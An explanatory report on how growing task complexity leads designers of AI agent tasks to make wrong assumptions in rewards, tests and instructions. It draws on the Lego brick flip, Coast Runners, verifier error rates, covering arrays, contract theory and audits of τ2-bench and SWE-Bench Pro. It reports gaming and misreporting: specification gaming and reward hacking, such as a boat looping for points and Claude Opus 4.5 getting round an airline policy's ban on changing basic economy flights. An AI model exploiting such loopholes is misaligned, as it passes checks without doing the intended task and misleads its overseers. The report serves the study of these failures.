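# Why increasingly complex tasks raise the risk of incorrect assumptions in specification design

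## What is a task specification, and what does it take for granted?

A task specification is everything that defines success for an AI agent, a program that takes actions towards a goal by, for example, running code, clicking through a website or moving a robot arm. It consists of the instructions the agent receives, the environment it acts in, the tests that check its work, and the reward it earns. People write all of this before the agent starts, and they always take some things for granted when they do.

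Barber and Denain, who interviewed builders of such tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of making a pivot table (a kind of summary table) of revenue by region from a raw dataset. The instruction is the sentence asking for the table. The environment is an imitation of Excel with the dataset in it, plus the actions the agent can take there. The test compares the agent's sheet with a reference solution, which is known to be right. The reward is the resulting score, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

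Tasks for coding agents have much the same structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a standard set of 89 tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. Each task has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system holding the files for the job), a suite of tests and a solution that demonstrates one valid approach, which coding researchers often call the gold patch. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a collection of longer jobs in the same format, the agent sees only the instruction, so if the instruction and the tests conflict, it cannot look up which one counts.

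In *TerminalWorld* (2026), another set of command-line tasks, "task specification" means only the instruction. The wider sense, which also includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues on the blog of the AI company DeepMind. The wider sense is better for tracing mistakes, because a faulty test misdirects an agent just as a badly worded request does.

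### How a reward shapes behaviour

Many agents learn their tasks by reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts, and a verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, determines whether each one earns the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers that control its behaviour, to make what it did in the rewarded attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the agent learns nothing, because the procedure has no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

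The designer's intention can affect training only through the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that training optimises what the verifier rewards, not what its designer had in mind.

A task specification can differ from the intended task because designers can seldom measure what they want directly. Instead, they measure a proxy, a quantity that usually goes along with it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on code) stands in for working code. Designers who use a proxy assume that it will keep matching what they want, even for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

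### The Lego brick

The standard illustration is a robotics experiment at DeepMind. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt was limited to 7.5 seconds.

The obvious reward, one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise, did not work. An arm that starts out moving at random practically never stacks two bricks, so there was no success to reinforce. The team therefore added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In the published version, bringing the fingers to the first brick earned 0.125, grasping it earned 0.25, and completing the stack earned 1.

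The reward for grasping used height as a proxy. A brick counted as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table because, as the team wrote in its list of rewards, this is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But the program had to measure height from a particular point on the brick, and in one version the designers mistakenly chose the bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised that face above the threshold, and collected the reward without the grasp the designers wanted.

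Krakovna and colleagues made this their main example. The designer wanted the red block on top of the blue one, but the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the red block over. Their wording suggests that a higher face earned a bigger reward. When Krakovna posted *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why the agent had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the face even higher. A reply from the authors' side corrected the account, explaining that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the bottom face above 3 cm. Flipping the block on the table therefore earned as much as stacking it upside down, and was much easier. The flip did not earn the separate reward for stacking, so the mistake was in one intermediate reward.

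The written assumption, that a brick 3 cm up is in the hand, is reasonable for the brick as a whole. Applying it to the bottom face requires a further assumption, that the brick stays the right way up. This second assumption failed, and it does not appear in the published list of rewards.

Krakovna and colleagues list what a fuller specification would have included, even for a task with only two bricks on a table. The bottom face must be high off the floor, the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. They remark that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

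In this report, "task complexity" means the number of such conditions and how they interact. It differs from length and difficulty. Adding up ten thousand figures takes a long time and proving a deep theorem is hard, but each task has only one condition to meet, that the sum is right or that the proof is valid. Stacking bricks is quick and easy enough for a small child, but it requires several conditions to hold at once.

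Interactions between conditions also caused trouble in the Lego experiment. Popov and colleagues mention two further surprises from the same design work. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Rewarding grasping and rewarding stacking are each reasonable, but the way they were combined caused the second failure.

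### Stated and unstated assumptions

An assumption is anything that must be true for the specification to capture what the designer wants, whether or not anyone stated it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a Georgetown University brief for policymakers, distinguishes three kinds of specification that help to locate assumptions. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as for a robot to move a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot ends up doing.

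The design matches the ideal only if certain assumptions hold. The mug formula uses keeping a distance as a proxy for not breaking things. This assumes that things break only when the robot comes near them, which would be false if the robot could knock over a mug from a distance by pulling on the tablecloth.

Some assumptions are written down, like the sentence about the 3 cm, which a colleague could have read and then asked how the program measured height. Others are never written down, and Krakovna and colleagues think this kind is more common. They say the assumptions behind a bad specification are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer", such as the possibility that the routing software in a system for directing traffic has bugs. A reviewer can't check an unwritten assumption until somebody thinks of it. In the Lego case, the written assumption was so plausible that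 a reviewer would probably have accepted it without noticing the unwritten one it depended on.

Krakovna and colleagues classify the Lego brick example as a failure to capture the desired outcome, and use "incorrect assumptions" mainly for mistakes about the environment, such as the physics of a simulator. Another LessWrong reader doubted that this division was natural, asking what else could go wrong if a reward really captured the human idea of the task. The reply was that even a perfect idea of the task needs an implementation, which rests on beliefs about the environment. That is fair, but the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. A designer who measures the height of the brick's bottom face has left something out of the definition of stacking, and has also made a mistake about what a brick on a table can do. The broad definition of an assumption covers both errors.

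### False acceptance and false rejection

When an assumption fails, the verifier can reward a wrong result (a false acceptance) or refuse a right one (a false rejection). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) illustrates false acceptance with code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. Gupta and Joshi illustrate false rejection with a mathematics checker that compares text, and so marks the answer "0.5" wrong when the reference answer is "1/2". They also cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

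Let R be 1 if the verifier accepts a result and 0 if it rejects it, and let c be 1 if the result is what the designer wanted and 0 if it is not. A false acceptance is R = 1 with c = 0, and its rate, P(R = 1 | c = 0), is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong result. A false rejection is R = 0 with c = 1, and its rate is P(R = 0 | c = 1). Much of the literature calls these false positives and false negatives. Training raises the average of R without using c in the calculation.

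The designer decides what counts as c = 1. Gupta and Joshi note that when an agent reaches a correct answer through faulty steps, accepting it is a false acceptance if the designer wants sound reasoning, but not an error if the designer wants only the answer.

The flipped brick is both a false acceptance and a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many recent papers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses that term for models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Specification gaming exploits a loophole, which is a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task.

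A false acceptance can occur when an agent makes an honest attempt but writes a buggy program, and the tests check too little to catch the bug. Moya and colleagues count both this and a clever shortcut as "hacks", because the verifier makes the same mistake in each case and training reinforces both. One way to expose either is to run held-out tests, which are tests of the same task that the agent never sees while it works or trains.

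### The claim about complexity

This report examines a claim that Krakovna and colleagues make almost in passing, at the end of a paragraph about simulator bugs. They write that once tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail, "researchers are more likely to introduce incorrect assumptions during specification design".

The post asserts this but does not measure it. It does not count assumptions, compare simple specifications with complex ones, or define a scale of complexity for making that comparison. It does draw on a collection of around 60 examples of specification gaming, but a list of failures cannot give a failure rate because it leaves out every specification that worked.

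Others have made similar claims on similar grounds. Popov and colleagues had already observed that a good shaping reward may be easy to construct for a simple problem but is often far from obvious for a composite one. Their observation reflects one team's experience and concerns effort as much as error. Rudner and Toner write that the more complex the task, the harder it is to find a good proxy, but they also give examples rather than measurements. These sources show only that the claim is plausible and that several people who know the field believe it.

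The same post also claims that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer wanted. This claim is about the effect of improving the agent while the specification stays the same. It is easy to confuse with the complexity claim, which is about how likely the designer is to make a mistake in the specification in the first place, but either claim could be true without the other.

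The effects of task complexity and agent capability are hard to separate in practice. A wrong assumption about a brick does no visible harm until an agent turns the brick over, so the errors people notice depend on how good their agents are at finding them. Developers also tend to give more complex tasks to more capable agents. If reports of specification gaming become more frequent, the cause could be worse specifications, more capable agents, or both. Researchers could test the effect of complexity by keeping the agent fixed and varying the tasks, or by having people search simple and complex specifications for mistakes. To test the effect of capability, they could train weak and strong agents on the same flawed specification.

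## Why does a designer miss more as a task becomes more complex?

As a task gains features, the number of ways they can combine grows much faster than the number of features. Krakovna and colleagues did not explain why complexity should lead to incorrect assumptions, but this is a simple argument for it.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, uses the example of a word processor with ten text effects, among them bold, italic, small caps, subscript and superscript, each of which is either on or off. Suppose a designer wants a coding agent to write the function that applies these effects, and the designer has to write the tests for it.

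The obvious plan of writing one test per text effect doesn't cover combinations. Bold and small caps can be used together, but subscript and superscript are incompatible, so someone has to decide what should happen when a user selects both. Separate tests of subscript and superscript could both pass without the designer noticing that this decision was needed.

### Counting the combinations

Among n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

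| On/off features | Tests, at one per feature | Pairs | Triples | Settings of all features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

Between ten features and forty, the number of tests grows fourfold, the number of pairs about 17-fold and the number of triples about 82-fold.

These figures count the places where a designer could miss a condition, but most of those places have no condition to miss. Underlining, for example, works the same way whether or not the text is italic. But the designer has to know which pairs are harmless, and treating a pair as harmless without checking it is an assumption. The Lego team's rewards for grasping and stacking looked harmless together, but the agent did not let go of the brick.

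### A simple model of error

Suppose a specification depends on n details, and the designer gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that every detail is right is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 0.90 for 10 details, 0.37 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 500.

More care helps, but the amount needed rises with the number of details. A designer who makes one mistake per thousand details, rather than one per hundred, gets all 500 right with probability 0.61. To reach 0.90, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 4,700. Each time the number of details doubles, the designer has to about halve the error rate to keep the same chance of a flawless specification.

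Nobody has measured the 0.99, and the model assumes that mistakes are independent when they tend to cluster. A designer who misunderstands one part of a job will probably get several related details wrong. In the extreme case, the details are either all right or all wrong, and the chance of a flawless specification stays at 0.99 however many details there are. The average number of mistakes is the same either way, five in a specification with 500 details. If mistakes are independent, nearly every specification of that size contains a few, whereas in the extreme case one in a hundred is wrong throughout and the rest are perfect. Real projects presumably fall in between, so the model probably exaggerates how quickly the chance of a flawless specification falls as details are added.

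The model also holds p fixed as n grows, which could be wrong in either direction. A designer with 500 details to consider may give each one less thought, or may have a bigger team and reuse parts that other people have already tested.

### Length and difficulty are different things

In this model, n is the number of conditions a result must meet. A task can take longer or require more skill without n increasing.

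Arranging one meeting for eight people takes a few minutes and no special skill, but the result depends on time zones, working hours, who must attend, the size of the room, and whether it is acceptable to move another meeting.

People confuse complexity, length and difficulty partly because they often occur together. A long task tends to accumulate conditions because later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones. Rudner and Toner list three reasons why a good specification is hard to find: complex objectives and environments are hard to describe in simple equations, systems struggle to learn even simple objectives that take many decisions to reach, and systems encounter situations their designers did not foresee. Only the second reason is about length, and it concerns the agent's difficulty in learning rather than the designer's mistakes.

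### The conditions that nobody lists

So far the designer has had a list of details and has sometimes made a mistake on one. Care can reduce such mistakes, but it helps much less with details missing from the list.

The computer scientist John McCarthy described this difficulty in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper on a form of logical reasoning called circumscription. In the old puzzle of that name, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When you object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". You rule out bridges, so he proposes a helicopter, and when you rule out helicopters, he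 proposes a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might leak, lack oars, or meet a sea monster.

McCarthy called the general difficulty the qualification problem. Stating fully when a real-world action will succeed would require listing an impractical number of conditions, and no finite list would be complete because someone could always think of another. For example, a rowboat will get you across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks, neither is broken, and they fit each other, among other conditions.

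McCarthy's proposed remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to the conclusion that nothing relevant exists beyond what follows from the problem statement and common sense. He wrote that it works as a rule of inference in puzzles, which come with a convention that nothing else is around, but is only a rule of conjecture in life, since there may really be a bridge. Designers reason in much the same way when they write a specification, usually without noticing. But the agent need not make the same conjecture, and it can receive reward for finding the bridge.

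The qualification problem shows that in an open environment there is always some risk of missing a condition, even for a task as simple as crossing a river in a rowboat. It does not by itself show that the risk grows with complexity. That conclusion also requires that each new object or tool in a task bring unstated conditions of its own, which seems right for most practical work. It is less obvious for closed worlds such as chess, where the rules specify every legal move, although a program that implements those rules can still contain bugs.

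### Why a sensible designer stops early

Economists and lawyers know a similar problem from contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare designing a reward with drafting an agreement between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Ideally, they would have a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

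Some gaps in contracts exist because the drafters could not think of everything. Others exist because at some point another hour of drafting costs more than it is likely to save, and still others concern things that no court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each in reward design: side effects nobody foresaw, engineering effort the designers chose not to spend, and goals that no known technique can turn into a working reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

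Telling designers to be more careful has limited effect because covering each contingency takes work. If a task has many rare contingencies, most of them will not individually justify that work, and a sensible designer will leave them out. Adding provisions also carries risks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work in contract theory on how disputes and court errors become more likely as contracts grow more complex. Similarly, each check added to an AI task is more code that could itself be wrong, perhaps by rejecting a correct result.

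Human contracts work tolerably well because people fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before somebody puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it will ignore the vase, but a human mover whose contract pays only for carrying boxes will walk around it, because she knows that courts and employers consider not breaking things part of the deal and that ordinary decency requires it.

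Agents built on language models have probably narrowed this gap for instructions. They are trained on a lot of text about how people expect others to behave, and can often fill in a condition that the instruction left out. But a verifier that only counts boxes gives the same score whether or not the agent breaks the vase, so training on that score doesn't teach the agent to avoid breaking it.

Some tasks that look like one job are really several. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, fetching coffee also involves not hurting anyone in the break room. A result from economics is that when a principal can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts strongly draws effort away from the rest. They borrow an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which paying teachers based on test scores encourages test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a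 fixed salary may work better. Measuring one condition very well can therefore make a specification worse if other conditions go unmeasured.

### Does checking fall behind as agents gain tools?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build on Holmström and Milgrom's work to formalise the counting argument. They ask what share of an agent's behaviour its designers can check as the agent gains tools, such as a web browser, a database or a calendar.

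Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. If a constant fraction α of pairs interact, then T tools give at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects of quality. Checking each aspect takes the designer at least some fixed effort c, so a total effort of C(T) covers at most C(T)/c of them. If C(T) grows more slowly than T², the share of aspects the designer can check falls towards zero as T increases.

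Suppose that one pair of tools in ten interacts and the designers can make two checks per tool. With ten tools, there are about 15 aspects and 20 checks, enough to cover them all. With 100 tools, there are 595 aspects and 200 checks, so coverage is at most 34%. With 1,000 tools, coverage is at most 4%.

The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the premises. Budgets plausibly grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, though Wang and Huang offer no data on this. Their assumption that a constant fraction of tool pairs interact is more doubtful. They defend it by arguing that there would be little point in combining tools if none interacted, but some tools could interact while the fraction of interacting pairs shrinks as tools are added. If each tool exchanges data with at most five others, there are at most 2.5 interacting pairs per tool, however many tools there are,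 and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up.

Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single evaluator could judge the whole job. They answer that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, and so covers only one aspect of quality. But a single score can depend on many aspects of quality. A test suite that returns one pass or fail after a thousand checks depends on all of them, and in Wang and Huang's own model the agent maximises a single weighted sum.

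Lower coverage also doesn't necessarily lead to worse behaviour. Wang and Huang rely on an earlier proposition, which shows only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion, not that less coverage always causes more. The unchecked interactions might be unimportant, and an agent with a thousand tools may need only two for a given task. Wang and Huang do derive a testable prediction that the same model should do worse on unchecked aspects of quality when it has more tools, but they leave the experiment for future work.

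### Most software faults involve few conditions

The objection about tools that interact with only a few others applies to the whole counting argument, because engineers limit interactions on purpose. They divide a system into modules, parts that interact only through narrow interfaces. If a designer splits the forty features from earlier into eight modules of five, each module contains ten pairs, or 80 in total, and there are 28 pairs of modules. The designer then has 108 relationships to think about instead of 780.

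Real faults are also simpler than the table of combinations might suggest. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure recorded in 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. A single condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two or fewer accounted for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%.

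They found a similar pattern in other systems. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, only three involved more than two conditions, and none involved more than four. No recorded failure in the Mozilla web browser or the Apache web server needed more than six conditions. The medical device failures were easier to trigger than those in the NASA system, which was still under development, even though products already in use might be expected to have only obscure faults left. NIST's *Our Research Program* now cites thousands of failure reports, in which all or nearly all of the failures involved six variables or fewer.

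If this pattern holds, a tester does not need to try every combination. The ten text effects have 1,024 possible settings. But a tester who cares only about interactions among three or fewer effects has 120 triples to cover, each with eight on/off settings, for a total of 960 cases. Each test sets all ten effects at once, so it covers 120 of those cases. Kuhn and colleagues cover all 960 with 13 well-chosen tests. Such a set of tests is called a covering array.

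Results in Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, imply that the minimum for ten factors is 12 tests, not 13. The minimum grows very slowly as factors are added. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) proves that it is 18 for twenty factors. For forty factors, it is at most 26, according to a bound that Choi and colleagues quote from earlier work.

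This seriously weakens the simple counting argument. A designer who writes one test for each of forty features may miss most of the triples, but 26 well-chosen tests could exercise all 9,880 of them in every setting. It also weakens Wang and Huang's premise that each interaction adds a fixed amount of work, at least for running the tests.

### What covering arrays leave to the designer

A covering array supplies inputs, but someone still has to decide the right output for each one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. One of the 13 tests may well switch on subscript and superscript together, which is useful because the designer then has to decide what should happen. If the designer decides wrongly, the test will enforce the wrong answer, so the tests don't catch incorrect assumptions about what counts as success.

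The array also covers only the factors the designer put into it, and McCarthy's bridge would not be among them. Each factor needs a small number of distinct values, so testers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges and assume that all values within a range behave alike. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, which is true of much of what AI agents do.

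A fault that depends on few conditions can still be easy to miss. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its software could not handle a single condition, a horizontal velocity greater than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. To find the fault, the engineers needed to question whether software that suited the old rocket would suit the new one, rather than explore a trillion combinations.

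Similarly, modules reduce the number of interactions only if the parts affect one another through the interface alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a task's components may not be separable in this way, so improving one on its own could make the whole worse.

### Faults met by chance and faults an agent looks for

The failure reports behind the NIST findings record only faults that testers or users happened to encounter, and people seldom encounter rare combinations. Suppose a fault appears only when each of six factors, with ten possible values apiece, has one particular value. A random input has a one in a million chance of triggering it, so a few hundred random tests would almost certainly miss it and it would not appear in the data. However, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests of four-way to six-way combinations found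 every fault that exhaustive testing found, which is reassuring about ordinary software. It also warns that the method does not guarantee finding every defect.

By contrast, an agent that tried a million random inputs during training would trigger that fault at least once with probability 0.63. If triggering the fault earned a reward, training would make the agent more likely to trigger it again. Capable agents also do better than random trial, because they can read error messages, inspect files and work out what a test is likely to check.

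For a software company, tests that catch 98% of faults are excellent, because customers will seldom meet the rest. In the NASA data, the other 2% comes to about seven failures. An agent that is searching for reward may need only one such fault, provided that it leads to a false acceptance. Coverage should therefore be judged by the chance that the specification contains no exploitable mistake, which shrinks as conditions accumulate.

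An agent's search can also miss loopholes. The Lego arm never found the reward for stacking by moving at random, and an obscure loophole with no smaller rewards along the way can be just as hard to find. But the loophole the agent used was not obscure, because flipping the brick depended only on which way up the brick was. A covering array with a column for that factor would have tried it within the first few tests, but the designer would have had to think of the factor first.

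## What kinds of error do incorrect assumptions produce?

Nobody can list every factor in advance, but designers can learn which kinds of assumption tend to fail. Sorting errors by the assumption behind them helps designers choose the right repair. A simulator bug and a badly chosen reward can lead to equally absurd behaviour, so designers need to know whether to change the simulator or the reward.

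| What the designer assumes | How the assumption fails | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| The stated conditions are sufficient | A necessary condition is missing | False acceptance |
| Every stated condition is necessary | At least one is arbitrary | False rejection |
| The instructions and tests agree | The tests demand something that the instructions omit or contradict | False rejection |
| The proxy tracks the goal | The agent can raise the proxy without reaching the goal | False acceptance |
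| The environment behaves as intended | It has a bug, or conditions change | False acceptance |
| The judge can see what happened | A bad result looks like a good one | False acceptance |
| The agent cannot reach the answers or the verifier | It can | False acceptance |

Many real errors fit more than one row. The flipped Lego brick, for example, involved both a missing condition and a bad proxy.

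### Missing and unnecessary conditions

*On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, by Straub and Zelkowitz, describes two kinds of specification error as differences between two sets. P contains every system that solves the customer's problem, and S contains every system that satisfies the written specification. Ideally, P and S would be identical. If the specification leaves out a necessary condition, S includes systems that don't solve the problem (S − P). If it adds an unnecessary condition, S excludes some systems that would solve it (P − S). Straub and Zelkowitz add that most specifications have both faults.

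If S is the set of results that an AI task's verifier accepts and P is the set that the designer wants, then S − P contains the false acceptances and P − S contains the false rejections. Adding an acceptance condition can only shrink S and removing one can only enlarge it, so fixing one kind of error can easily cause the other.

Suppose a designer asks a coding agent for a list of a shop's customers without duplicates, and the test checks only for duplicates. An empty list passes. The designer notices this and requires the output to match the reference solution exactly, which rules out the empty list but also rejects a correct list in a different order. A better test would compare the names and ignore their order, but the designer may never have considered whether the order matters.

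Straub and Zelkowitz call an arbitrary restriction on the solution "implementation bias", and remark that some people leave specifications incomplete for fear of it. One of their examples comes from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, whose specifications for satellite simulators assumed the programming language FORTRAN and contained much of the program's design. This saved work while everyone used FORTRAN. When the programmers began their first project in another language, Ada, the same text became an arbitrary restriction, and someone had to rewrite the specifications first. Straub and Zelkowitz conclude that nobody can detect bias from the requirements alone, because it depends on where each requirement came from.

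The laboratory's records also give a rough idea of how common omissions are. Of 8,064 faults recorded from 1986 onwards, 41% were omissions, 37% faults of commission, in which someone put in something wrong, and 15% both. Straub and Zelkowitz argue that an omission is a fault in the specification, even if it is found in the code. This may be too broad, since a programmer can also forget something the specification states. The laboratory traced only about 16% of faults to requirements, specifications or design.

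Straub and Zelkowitz define a specification as correct if at least one system satisfies it and every system that satisfies it solves the problem. A correct specification can therefore still exclude good solutions. A team building one system can tolerate this because it needs only one good solution. The exclusion matters more when the specification is used to train an AI agent, because every solution rejected in training counts as a failure.

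### A route the airline's policy did not mention

It can be unclear whether a specification lacks a condition or has one too many. In some tasks from τ2-bench, a test set made by the company Sierra, an agent handles customer service for a fictional airline and must follow a written policy. The policy forbids changes to flights booked in basic economy, but it allows passengers with those tickets to change cabin and passengers in other cabins to change their flights.

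When a simulated customer with a basic economy ticket needed to travel two days later, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the cabin and then changing the flights. On other occasions, it cancelled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. These attempts lost marks because the grading required an outright refusal.

Anthropic has described this behaviour in two ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution that failed only because the benchmark did not allow for it, though it concedes that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking. Anthropic's longer technical account of the model describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and a route to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

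The right description depends on what the airline wants, which can't be checked because the airline is fictional. If it is willing to sell flexibility to anyone who pays for a better cabin, the customer received a legitimate service and the grader imposed an unnecessary condition. If it doesn't want any changes to these tickets, the grader was right and the policy lacked a condition. Anthropic's harsher description seems to fit better when the model downgrades the cabin again after changing the flights, because the upgrade then serves only to get around the rule.

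The gap in the policy was easy to close. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy's stated aim was to prevent all paths to a modification, not just direct ones.

Errors in these tasks also affected comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed several other faults in setup and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the difference. Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, although it submitted the changes to the benchmark's developers for anyone to inspect.

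The airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, had plainer faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Faults in the other 24 included answer keys with flight cancellations that the policy did not allow, and past dates that made the customer's request impossible.

### When the tests demand something else

Such contradictions are also common in coding benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark whose public part has 731 tasks. In each task, a model must add a feature to an existing software project. The solution has to pass new, hidden tests without breaking anything that already works.

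OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which it did not build, after finding serious faults in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, so the audit meant retracting its own advice. But OpenAI also had reason to dislike the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

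The audit began with an automated filter that looked at each task's instructions and tests, and at models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

In one review, OpenAI used investigator agents built on Codex. They could run the tests and inspect the project's files, which helped them separate real gaps in the instructions from ambiguities that a competent programmer could resolve by reading nearby code. Several agents examined each task independently, and a researcher made the final judgment. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

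In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from the instructions, tests and gold patch before seeing the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the counts exclude any faults that the filter missed in the other 445. The engineers were stricter than the agents, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task. The engineers' judgments about what was wrong overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

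OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of implementation that the instructions do not mention, and so reject working solutions.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions can pass.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

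The Decoder gives an example of a contradiction from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Overly strict tests and underspecified instructions are often the same mismatch between tests and instructions. Suppose a test requires a function to have a particular name that the instructions don't give. The instructions are underspecified if another program needs to call the function by that name, but the test is too strict if any name would do. This may be one reason the engineers often put several labels on one task.

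Low-coverage tests are the only issue that mainly causes false acceptances. The engineers selected this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, whereas the agents did so for only 4.1%, or about 30. Lenient tests may be harder to notice than tests that wrongly reject solutions, because a pass leaves no failure to investigate.

OpenAI blames many of the faults on where the tasks came from. The benchmark's makers extracted them automatically from the histories of software projects, where people had written the descriptions for colleagues and settled the details through long discussion. The tests checked one particular change and were never intended as a general standard for solving the problem. The mistaken assumption was that descriptions and tests that had served a team would also work for a model that could not ask questions.

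### A boat race scored by points

The standard example of a bad proxy is the score in Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the game, using the score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, quotes the researchers' account of an agent steering a boat in a game. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

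The points had worked as a proxy when people played because people knew they were in a race. The proxy also depended on the layout of the course. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. A designer who examined only the scoring rule could have missed the problem.

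Krakovna and colleagues treat the points in Coast Runners as a shaping reward, and note that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every state of the game a value Φ, such as the distance travelled along the course. If later rewards are not discounted, moving from state s to state s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). These differences add up to zero around a closed loop, so going in circles earns nothing. But this only guarantees that the shaping does no harm to a main reward that is already right, and in Coast Runners the score was the whole reward.

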